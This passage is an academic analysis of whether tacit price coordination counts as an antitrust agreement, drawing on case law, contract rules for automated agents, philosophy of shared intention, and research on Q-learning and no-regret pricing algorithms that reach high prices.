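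Kovacic, Marshall, Marx and White (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, proposed ranking plus factors by how strongly they point to explicit collusion. They called the strongest ones "super plus factors", such as transfers between rivals. In the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, producers that had sold more than their allotted share bought from producers that had sold less. Sellers have very little reason to make such transfers without an agreement, so a transfer is strong evidence of one, even though many cartels make none. Shop B's purchases of grinders at full retail price, in the example from contract law, would be evidence of this kind. High prices and a concentrated market rank much lower, because they also occur with tacit collusion.

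### Whether interdependence is itself an agreement

In *Twombly*, Souter relied partly on a 1962 article by Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, for the view that interdependent pricing isn't conspiracy. Turner argued that any sensible seller with few rivals considers how they will react. If shop A's owner knows that shop B will match a price cut, a law against acting on that knowledge would require her to behave irrationally. It would also leave her without a lawful price to charge unless a court set one.

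Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in 1969 that each seller keeps its price high by choice and could choose otherwise. He compared this restraint to an offer that rivals accept by keeping their own prices high. On this view, tacit collusion resembles an ordinary cartel in form as well as effect, and penalties could deter both. The comparison is weakest on acceptance. Shop B may keep its price at 1.92 only because it fears a price war, in which case it has given in to a threat it inferred for itself, without accepting any offer.

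By 2015 Posner had changed his mind, and he wrote in the text-messaging case that tacit collusion is lawful and probably should be. He argued that a ban might force sellers to prove that their prices only covered costs and a reasonable return, which would make courts regulate prices. It might also discourage new competitors, since a company that entered a concentrated market and charged the going price would be breaking the law.

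Posner was answering Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor whose *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) attacks the distinction between tacit collusion and agreement. Buyers pay the same price, 1.92, in both cases. No court will enforce a price-fixing promise, so even an explicit cartel has to rely on the threat of retaliation, just as silent rivals do. Kaplow also describes a paradox of proof, in which evidence that a market makes coordination easy can weaken the case for an agreement, because the sellers may not have needed one. Defendants can therefore have their best defence in the markets where buyers are most exposed to coordinated pricing. Posner reasoned this way about the four carriers, since having so few firms made a cartel easier to run but also made follow-the-leader pricing easier.

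Kaplow's argument about retaliation explains how sellers keep the price at 1.92 better than it explains how they reach it. Since the grinder market has many stable outcomes, including the competitive price, talking could help the shops settle on a profitable one, which gives courts some reason to consider communication. On remedies, Kaplow replies that courts could impose fines and damages without dictating prices, and that they already estimate competitive prices when they calculate cartel damages. This answers the objection that judges cannot estimate those prices, but it doesn't fully answer Turner, because a shop owner who has never contacted her rival would have to guess which prices were too high, while cartel members know in advance what they must not do.

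William Page argues in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) that rivals can agree without exchanging explicit promises, but only if they communicate their intentions in some way and then act on them. Courts then have a practical remedy, because they can forbid the communication without regulating the price. Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that the main reasons for tolerating ordinary tacit collusion are the difficulty of proving it and the difficulty of remedying it, but that neither justifies tolerating tacit collusion by algorithms.

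Page's approach is harder to apply when the messages are prices. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines over their shared fare database. It alleged that they negotiated fare increases before passengers paid them, by posting increases with future start dates and then revising or withdrawing them depending on how the others responded. The airlines settled. A grinder price at which customers are buying is harder to treat as communication in Page's sense, because it serves an ordinary commercial purpose whether or not a rival is watching.

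### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

One of the best-known examples of suspicious parallel conduct comes from dealers on the American stock market Nasdaq. In the early 1990s, they posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each share, usually in steps of an eighth of a dollar, and earned the difference, called the spread. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges traded across the full range of eighths. If every quote is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at the quoted prices would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125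 if the spread were an eighth.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. In a second paper, Christie, Harris and Schultz found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had made the change together.

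Christie and Schultz tested one innocent explanation, that traders use round prices to save time when they negotiate, and found that it did not account for the pattern. It also fits badly with the sudden change, since negotiating did not become easier overnight. Other economists pointed to "preferencing", in which brokers sent orders to favoured dealers who promised to match the best available price. A dealer who narrowed the spread would win few extra orders, so each had little reason to do it. Preferencing explains wide spreads better than it explains why dealers avoided every other price step and then stopped doing so within days.

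The abrupt change does not prove an agreement either. The newspaper reports were a common cause, and each dealer could have decided separately that quoting in odd eighths had become safer. Dealers who had only followed a custom, each expecting criticism or retaliation for breaking it, would have had the same reason to change as dealers who had made an agreement.

In 1996 the Justice Department sued 24 securities firms, alleging that their traders followed a common quoting convention and pressured those who broke it, including by telephone. The department's evidence went beyond quotes and included recordings of traders' calls. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let compliance staff record and monitor a sample of future calls. In a separate class action, investors settled with 37 firms for about $1.03 billion. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether the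 missing odd eighths would have proved an agreement without the telephone evidence.

### Concerted practices in the European Union

EU law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Dyestuffs* case (1972), the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies, without concluding an agreement, knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The category therefore covers understandings too loose to count as contracts. But companies may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, so it doesn't cover tacit collusion through market behaviour alone.

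In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. The European Commission had accused producers from several countries of concerting the prices they announced to paper makers each quarter. The announcements came close together and the prices were often the same. Experts appointed by the Court found another plausible explanation. Paper makers wanted early notice of prices because pulp was a large part of their costs, and buyers and agents quickly passed the news from one producer to another. The Court annulled the Commission's finding that the producers had concerted their announced prices.

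In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system whose administrator sent them a notice that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. It then changed the software to apply the cap, although agencies could take extra technical steps to offer bigger discounts. The European Court held that a court could presume that an agency that knew of the notice had taken part in a concerted practice, but that sending the notice did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the plan to the authorities or offering other evidence, such as evidence that it had regularly given larger discounts.

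In both the Lithuanian agencies' case and the Texas film distributors' case, someone proposed a common plan to competitors, who then carried it out. Neither decision would let a court presume participation from matching prices if there were no such plan.

### Comparison with the contract test

| Element | Agreement implied in fact | Section 1 | EU concerted practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Both sides intend to contract | Conscious commitment to a common scheme | Knowing cooperation in place of competition |
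| Offer and acceptance | Conduct must amount to both | Joining a known common plan is enough | Knowing of a plan and failing to object can be enough |
| Consideration | Each side gives something in exchange | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Certainty | Terms must be clear enough to enforce | A common purpose is enough | A common course of conduct is enough |
| Other explanations | A more probable one defeats the claim in the US; a possible one does in England | Evidence must tend to exclude action without agreement | For parallel conduct alone, any plausible one defeats the claim |

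Competition law is less strict than contract law about the elements that make a contract enforceable. If both shop owners had accepted a vendor's written proposal to "keep grinder prices healthy", they might be liable under competition law despite the kind of vagueness that defeated the supplier's contract claim in *Baird*.

Competition courts are often stricter about competing explanations than the Court was in the barracks case. Under *Matsushita*, a plaintiff loses if the only evidence is conduct that fits agreement and independent action equally well. *Wood Pulp* is stricter still when parallel conduct is the only evidence, and comes close to the English counterfactual test. The grinder log would fail under all of these standards.

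Authority matters less in competition law than it did in *Panther Brands*, where it decided the case. A company usually cannot escape a price-fixing claim by showing that it never authorised its sales manager to fix prices. The plaintiff must still identify someone at the company who joined the scheme, which is harder when a program chose every price.

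## Whose understanding counts when software sets the price

A court that infers an agreement between two shops has to find that someone on each side shared an understanding with someone on the other. When software chose every price, that someone could be the owner who installed the agent, the person who built it, or the agent itself.

### The owner who installed the agent

Contract law already has rules for deals that programs make without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every American state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. The Act treats a program as a tool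 of the person who uses it. The intention required for a contract comes from how people programmed and used the tool.

The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to copy into their own legislation. Under Article 7, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this applies even if the user did not know about the particular operation or expect its result.

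Applied to the grinder shops, these rules would make each shop responsible for its own agent's price of 1.92. Two shops charging the same price is only parallel conduct. If the agents had exchanged messages and promised each other never to go below 1.92, attribution would stop the owners from blaming the software. But attribution can't create an agreement that the agents didn't make. In the guide, attribution identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines whether that person is liable.

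Competition authorities attribute software's acts to its owner in much the same way. In *Agentic AI*, a law-firm article from April 2026, Prompers, Ford and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines that compare an algorithm to an employee under the firm's control. A firm therefore can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. But the guidelines are about pricing practices that would be illegal offline, and the lawyers point out that purely parallel conduct is not illegal. They expect enforcers to ask whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusion. That is a sensible test of carelessness, but carelessly letting prices rise does not amount to an agreement.

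An owner may know exactly what is happening and still have no agreement with her rival. Suppose shop A's owner chose her agent because it had a reputation for avoiding price wars. She knows that shop B uses a similar agent, and she has watched both prices settle at 1.92. She could switch her agent off but likes the profits. Leaving it running is like a human seller keeping a price high because the rival would match a cut, except that she is choosing software instead of a price. Turner's defence of interdependent pricing covers her too. The case would be different if shop B's owner had proposed that they both install such agents and leave them on, and she had gone along with it.

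### The person who built it

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when two programs had made a contract without any human noticing. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program made about 98 per cent of the trades that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Six days later the existing orders had nearly run out. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

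That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other people's orders. When there were too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

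Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Four of the five judges assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what its programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so they reasoned that it could do only what its programmer had designed it to do. The trial judge had considered only the programmer's state of mind while writing the software. The majority also considered his state of mind up to the time of each contract, along with that of anyone running the program. Otherwise, a person could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it and still plead ignorance.

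The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a buyer. Boonen had first set the fallback at a very high number, then lowered it to 50 and finally to 10. The trial judge had accepted that his main purposes were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he had not thought in detail about how such a trade might happen. The majority saw no reason to disturb those findings, so the trades stood. They also thought the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the contract.

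Lord Mance dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test ignored the circumstances in which the trades took place, because it would help Quoine only if Boonen had known in advance that every sale at his fallback price must be an error. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", preferred to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", showed what such a trader would have thought.

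The majority's approach gives a buyer of coffee grinders who wants to prove a cartel someone to question, but it may not establish an agreement. Suppose a programmer wrote shop A's agent to charge 1.92 as long as shop B did and to match any cut. He would know exactly what the program would do, but he could have written that rule without consulting anyone. If he built a reinforcement learner instead, he could not know its pricing strategy when he finished, because the program had not yet learned one. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had left for later cases the question of a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The longer period would cover an engineer who later studied the learned strategy and left it running, but that engineer would know about tacit collusion, not necessarily about an agreement.

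Boonen was also a director of the company that used his program. A shop that buys its agent from an outside vendor is less closely connected to the programmer's thoughts, and the court did not have to decide whether those thoughts would count as the shop's.

Mance would ask what a reasonable shopkeeper would conclude from the price log. He thought only one explanation fitted trades at 250 times the market rate. A year of prices at 1.92 has at least three possible explanations, so the shopkeeper would have no reason to settle on a cartel. Another problem is that the test concerns what people would have understood if they had been paying attention. Mance used it to release traders from a contract, but a court that used it to find an agreement would be attributing to the shop owners an understanding they never had. That is close to the fictional consent that the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished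 from real agreement in *Hercules*.

*Quoine* also had an easier starting point than a cartel case, because B2C2 and the two customers had all joined an exchange whose purpose was to turn matching orders into contracts. The only dispute was whether someone's knowledge could undo those contracts. The grinder shops never joined any arrangement under which matching prices would count as a bargain.

### What the agents themselves would need

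UNCITRAL rejects the idea that an automated system has a will of its own, and the Model Law avoids the word "autonomous" so as not to suggest otherwise. This settles who is answerable for an agent's acts, but not whether two agents could share an understanding in the ordinary sense. Three philosophers' well-known accounts of what people share when they act together can each be checked against a reinforcement learner that keeps a table of values and against a language-model agent.

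David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), described how people settle into common patterns such as driving on the same side of the road. Nearly everyone follows the pattern, expects others to follow it, and wants others to follow it as long as most people do. They would have felt the same about some other pattern if it had been established instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person has reason to believe it, has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on, usually because of some fact that everyone can see. Lewis's examples include contented oligopolists, who each want to price within the range they expect the others to choose. Two shops that keep to 1.92, but would have kept to 1.70 if that had become the custom, fit the description well.

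The table-based learner follows the pattern. It also has something like the right preferences, since the values in its table are higher after a round in which both shops charged 1.92 than after one in which shop B undercut. But the table lists only what each of the learner's own prices is likely to earn. It contains no forecast of shop B's next price, so any expectation about shop B is only implicit in the earnings figures. It also contains nothing that represents what shop B expects, so there is no common knowledge at all.

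A language model can at least put the necessary thoughts into words, such as that shop B will probably stay at 1.92 and expects shop A to do the same. If both models' instructions explain that each seller sees the other's prices, the price history could be the public fact that makes this common knowledge. A language model could therefore meet all of Lewis's conditions on paper, though what it writes may not describe what actually produces the price.

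Sellers who met Lewis's conditions for a convention would still not necessarily have an agreement. Lewis wanted to show that conventions can arise without agreement, for example because people follow a precedent or settle on an option that stands out. If two sellers have a convention of charging 1.92, and each knows that the other knows it, they are still only colluding tacitly.

According to Michael Bratman's *Shared Intention* (1993), when two people intend to paint a house together, each intends that they paint it. Each also intends that they do so because they both intend it, and through individual plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them. A seller that merely deters its rival lacks such an intention. It intends to hold its own price and treats the rival's restraint as something to predict and influence.

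The table-based learner does not meet the first condition, because it picks the price with the highest value each round and has no plan for what the two shops will do together. A language model could come closer. Lee's pricing agents write short notes for their own later use, so a model could carry an aim such as "keep both prices at 1.92" from one round to the next. It would also have to intend that shop B hold its price because B shares the aim, not merely because B fears retaliation. Even if both models had this intention, it would not be common knowledge. Neither could read the other's notes, and a posted price of 1.92 would give neither much reason to infer a joint intention, since a self-interested seller that feared a price war would charge the same price.

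Margaret Gilbert's account comes closest to what lawyers mean by an agreement. In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work, she argues that people who act together are jointly committed. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and both know this. Neither may then withdraw alone, and each is entitled to demand that the other comply and to complain if they don't. Gilbert thinks such commitments can exist even when their purpose is wrong, so her account can cover cartels, whose members may feel bound by bargains that no court would enforce.

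On her account, retaliation is different from a complaint about a broken commitment. When shop B matched shop A's cut in June, it made the cut unprofitable. If the shops had been jointly committed, shop B would have charged the same price, but it would also have been entitled to hold shop A to 1.92. The learner's table can contain a low value for cutting, but it cannot represent an entitlement. A language model might write in its notes that shop A "broke our understanding", which at least uses the language of commitment. But the note is private and shop A's posted prices are addressed to customers, so neither agent has openly expressed to the other a readiness to be jointly committed. For much the same reason, a price change rarely counts as assent under the objective theory.

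The two kinds of agent therefore fail Bratman's and Gilbert's tests for different reasons. The table-based learner can't represent a joint aim or what its rival expects. The language model may be able to represent both, but it has not communicated them. Two human shopkeepers who had never been in contact would fail for the same reason as the language model.

### Whether predictable behaviour is enough

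These tests assume that what goes on inside the agent matters. Daniel Dennett disagreed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and goals it would make sense for it to have. A chess player facing a computer usually takes the third approach, which Dennett called the intentional stance, and assumes that the machine wants to win and will see a good move. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

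Anyone who assumes that shop A's grinder agent wants profit, and that it believes shop B would match a price cut, can predict that it will stay at 1.92. On Dennett's view, that could be enough to say that the agent has the belief, even if the belief appears nowhere in its table.

Ned Block had raised an objection to views of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list prepared in advance. Block thought the machine would obviously not be intelligent, even though its behaviour would be. Defenders of Dennett can reply that nobody could build so large a list, but a pricing learner is a small lookup table. If each of two shops can charge fifteen different prices, last round's prices have 225 possible combinations, and an engineer can read off what the learner will do after each. An intentional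 description of the learner is then convenient but unnecessary for predicting the price. It is much more useful for a language model, which has no such table to read.

Even if Dennett's view is right, it also supports less than a plaintiff needs. "Shop A's agent expects shop B to retaliate" and "shop A's agent has agreed with shop B's" predict the same prices over the year, so the success of the prediction is no reason to prefer the second description. Their predictions would differ if shop A could offer a discount that shop B couldn't detect. An agent that kept prices up only because it feared retaliation would have no reason to withhold that discount, but an agent committed to an agreement would.

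### Conduct and cognition

Some economists think the price is what matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents compete in a simulated market and deliberately did not try to identify the reasoning that led to high prices. They argue that high prices harm buyers whatever process produces them. They add that nobody can verify how human executives reason either, so enforcement against tacit collusion targets "conduct, not cognition".

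This argument works better as a case for changing the law than as a description of it. American law does not forbid tacit collusion in itself, so conduct matters in a Section 1 case only as evidence of an understanding. Keppo and colleagues look for prices that converge and stay above the competitive level. The two grinder shops would meet both criteria if each followed the same trade handbook and ignored the other.

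Software is partly comparable to executives, since courts can't read executives' minds either and infer agreements from what they did. But judges and jurors have a lifetime's experience of why people hold secret meetings or suddenly abandon a profitable plan, and lawyers can question an executive under oath. Judges and jurors have no comparable experience of why a program's table of values settles on 1.92. The same pattern of prices is therefore weaker evidence of an understanding when a program produced it, unless something else connects the program to what a person intended.

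### Reading human intentions from the software

The design of the software may provide that connection. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who developed, adjusted, deployed or used it. The goal the system pursues would be evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would indicate what they could foresee, and its safeguards would show how much care they took. The system would not become a legal person. Much of the evidence would come from technical records, such as logs of the risks the system flagged or the reward function, the formula that scores a learner's results during training.

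During the drafting of the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a similar idea, that a person's state of mind could show in how a system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used. The commission omitted the rule because legal requirements vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors in each case.

Most of what Mukherjee and Chang would measure is evidence of fault rather than agreement. If shop A's agent had logged a forecast that shop B would match any price cut, the log would help to show that shop A's owner could have foreseen high prices. A missing safeguard might show that she was careless. Neither would show that she had an understanding with shop B's owner. Mukherjee and Chang also draw on an American doctrine that treats the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. That can establish what one shop knew, but an agreement requires an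 understanding between two shops.

Evidence about goals is more promising. Mukherjee and Chang contrast a system rewarded for getting round copyright protections, which would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, with one told to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences, which might show only recklessness or negligence. An instruction to maximise a shop's own long-run profit is even less revealing, because every seller wants that. But suppose an expert found that shop A's learner was rewarded for the two shops' combined profit. At the monopoly price, the shops together earn about 0.675 a round. If shop A makes its best one-round undercut, its own profit rises to 0.412 but the total falls to 0.613. A learner with this reward would have no reason to undercut, even if shop B could never retaliate.

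An owner who cared only about her own profit would have little reason to choose that reward unless she expected shop B to choose it too. If shop B's learner had the same reward, the court would have evidence of a shared aim that matching prices could not provide. The court would still have to find out whether the owners chose the reward together or a vendor built it into both shops' software without telling them.

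## How learning agents reach high prices without communicating

Two learners can both end up charging 1.92 even when each one's reward depends only on its own shop's profit. Researchers have identified several ways this can happen. In some, a learner responds to the other shop's price cuts, while in others it doesn't, or it keeps its price high only because it never discovered that a cut would raise its profit.

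### How Q-learning works

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps a table of values. For the learners that Calvano and colleagues built, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action is the learner's next price. With fifteen possible prices there are 225 states, so the table has 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. The number in a cell, called Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and then charging whichever prices look best.

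After each round, the learner updates the cell for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the new state)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose both shops charged 1.92 last round and δ is 0.95. In the table of shop A's learner, the cell for staying at 1.92 contains 6.75, the value of earning 0.3375 a round for ever. The cell for cutting to 1.66 contains 6.80, so the learner cuts and earns 0.412. In the new state, with shop A at 1.66 and shop B at 1.92, the highest value in the table is only 6.30, because low prices have usually followed such a cut. If α is 0.15, the update is:

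new Q = 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.30) ≈ 6.74

The cell for cutting the price now holds a lower value than the cell for keeping it, so the next time both shops charge 1.92, the learner will keep its price. It has learned to avoid a price war without predicting anything about shop B.

A learner sometimes picks prices at random to find better ones. This is called exploration, and it becomes rarer over time. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, a learner picks at random in about two thirds of rounds after 100,000 rounds of training, but in under 2 per cent after a million. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy under certain conditions, but two learners have no such guarantee because each is estimating the value of its prices against a rival that keeps changing.

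### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session normally ended when neither learner's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. For combinations in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 rounds on average. For each combination, the average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the case they examined in detail, and fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

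Making the learners short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 0.12. Learners with no memory of past prices also gained little. Both results fit the idea that retaliation holds prices up, since a short-sighted seller ignores future losses and a seller without memory can't retaliate.

In the best-known test, researchers waited until the learners had settled, then forced one to make the most profitable one-round undercut. The other learner cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the other learner dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Undercutting reduced the first learner's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

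Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a reward-and-punishment strategy. After small forced cuts, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. This is their best evidence that the system was not just drifting back to its resting point. Harsher responses were also correlated with higher profits across the 10,000 combinations (0.76).

If that reading is right, the learners' behaviour is interdependent in the legal sense, or close to it. The June week at the grinder shops would be a mild example.

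### Prices that stay high because nobody tests them

The learners may instead have failed to find a profitable undercut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that some economists call collusion "genuine" when a reward-and-punishment scheme sustains it and "spurious" when the algorithms have missed a profitable undercut. It also summarises a 2023 paper by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who attributed seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. As exploration fades, a learner keeps visiting the few states around its usual prices. Its estimates for other states remain rough because they date from early training, when the rival chose prices largely at random. If the estimate for a good undercut is too low, the learner never tries it again and so never corrects the error.

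Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel questioned the forced-cut test. They showed that a price cut, a response and a return to high prices can come from pairs of strategies that are neither stable nor reward-and-punishment schemes, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. A proper test would have to check every way of deviating. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel did this for a market with two possible prices, but with fifteen there are too many strategies to list.

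Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of learners in the fifteen-price market, switched the learning off, and calculated the most profitable way to play against each learner's finished table. The learners charged about 1.78 on average, which corresponds to a profit-based collusion index of roughly 0.87, close to the 2020 result. Forcing a learner to undercut for one round was again unprofitable, in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best long-run plan against the same rival would have raised a learner's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. There was only one pair in which both learners were already playing as profitably as they could.

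Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one learner to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. The other usually responded with a price drop much like the one that followed an undercut. In nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same resting point from every possible state. They conclude that the return follows from the shape of the two tables and is not a response to cheating.

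The last two findings are weaker evidence against the punishment reading than they look. A seller that answered every departure from the usual prices with a price war would still deter undercutting. In the collusive equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn illustrate for their three-price market, every departure leads first to the competitive price and then back to the high one. The profitable plan is a more serious problem for that reading, because a threat can't explain why a seller holds its price if ignoring the threat would be more profitable.

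It is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, where in about half the sessions of the main experiment each learner ended up playing a best response to the other at the prices they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that paper's check covered only one-step changes, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. Training explains part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent, but this is a small sample.

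Newer algorithms reach high prices faster, but the evidence on whether threats of punishment sustain those prices remains mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced learner that can charge any price instead of choosing from a grid. The learner could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In the same limited test as in 2020, learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations.

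If the grinder shops changed prices once a day, a Q-learner would take more than 2,300 years to complete 850,000 rounds and 137 years to complete 50,000. If they repriced every minute, those times would fall to about 590 days and 35 days. An owner who uses a Q-learner would therefore have to train it in a simulated market first. Language-model agents can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds, according to Lee.

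Whoever trains a pricing agent also decides how much it explores, and that choice may not favour low prices. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analysed two firms that each choose an exploration setting for their own Q-learner. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than they would in one-shot competition. A firm could therefore choose a setting that leads to high prices to increase its own profits, without any contact with its rival.

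### Learners whose errors line up

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied even simpler learners, which don't remember past prices or take future profit into account. These learners can't carry out a threat, yet they choose jointly profitable actions for long periods. Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause "spontaneous coupling".

A version of the grinder market in which each shop can charge only 1.47 or 1.92 can show how learning agents reach high prices. Each shop earns 0.337 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the cheaper shop earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. The low price therefore earns more in a single round, whatever the rival charges. Each shop's learning agent keeps only two numbers, its estimates of what each price earns.

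While both shops charge 1.92, each learner's estimate for that price stays near 0.337. An occasional experiment with 1.47 earns 0.368, so after enough experiments one learner switches to the low price. The other learner's profits fall sharply, and it soon switches too. Both now earn 0.223, and their estimates for 1.47 fall towards 0.223. Their estimates for 1.92 change much less because they rarely charge it, so those estimates still largely reflect the time when both shops did. Before long, the estimate for 1.92 is the higher one in both tables, and both learners return to that price.

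In a log of these prices, one agent would cut its price, the other would match the cut, and both would raise their prices back together, as in the June week. The learners experiment separately, but their errors are correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the problem disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all its actions at the same speed. It can do this by calculating after every round what the other price would have earned. In simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, short-sighted learners that made this calculation also ended at the competitive price.

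Coupled learners don't fit neatly into the legal categories of independent and interdependent conduct. Each would have behaved differently against a different rival, so its conduct isn't strictly independent. But neither sets its price because of how the other is likely to react, so its conduct isn't interdependent either. Coupled learners are closer to sellers who misjudge demand because they ignore their rivals.

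The same process can divide a market. In a model of online advertising auctions, Banchio and Mantegazza show that bidding algorithms can learn to split the keywords between them, so that each advertiser wins its own subset. Bidders who had secretly agreed to share the market could produce the same split.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that competent sellers don't need threats to keep prices high. The behaviour of coupled learners left this question open because they are making a mistake. In the paper's model, one seller installs a "no-regret" algorithm, and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

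Regret compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned by sticking to one price throughout. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round:

regret = (profit from the best single price in hindsight − profit actually earned) / number of rounds

If a shop earned 250 over 1,000 rounds and would have earned 280 by always charging 1.60, its regret is 0.03 a round. A no-regret algorithm brings regret per round towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. This seems a sensible and competitive way to set prices.

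In the simplest version of the model, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. Suppose instead that the second seller picks its price at random each round from a fixed distribution. In 37 per cent of rounds it charges 1, and in the rest it charges between 0.37 and 1. The probabilities are set so that the first seller would earn about 0.37 a round on average at any price in that range. A slight change to them then makes a price just under 1 the first seller's best choice, and its no-regret algorithm gradually settles there.

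The first seller now sells in the 37 per cent of rounds when its rival charges 1. The second sells in the other 63 per cent, at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 a round, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. This average matches the level Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found in numerical calculations, although their proof guarantees only a smaller fraction of the monopoly price.

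Because the lottery never changes, the second seller can't use it to punish anyone. The second seller would earn less from a fixed price of 0.90, because the algorithm would learn to charge slightly less and take every sale. For a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that with some fixed lottery, neither seller could gain by changing its method, so both are optimising. The result depends on the second seller's choice, because the price falls to the competitive level if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms in this simple market.

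The second seller's software never reacts to its rival, but its owner may have chosen the lottery because she expected the first seller's algorithm to respond with high prices. Her decision would then be interdependent even though her software's conduct is not. She might instead have found the lottery by trial and error, without knowing what kind of rival she faced.

### Traders that learn to hold back

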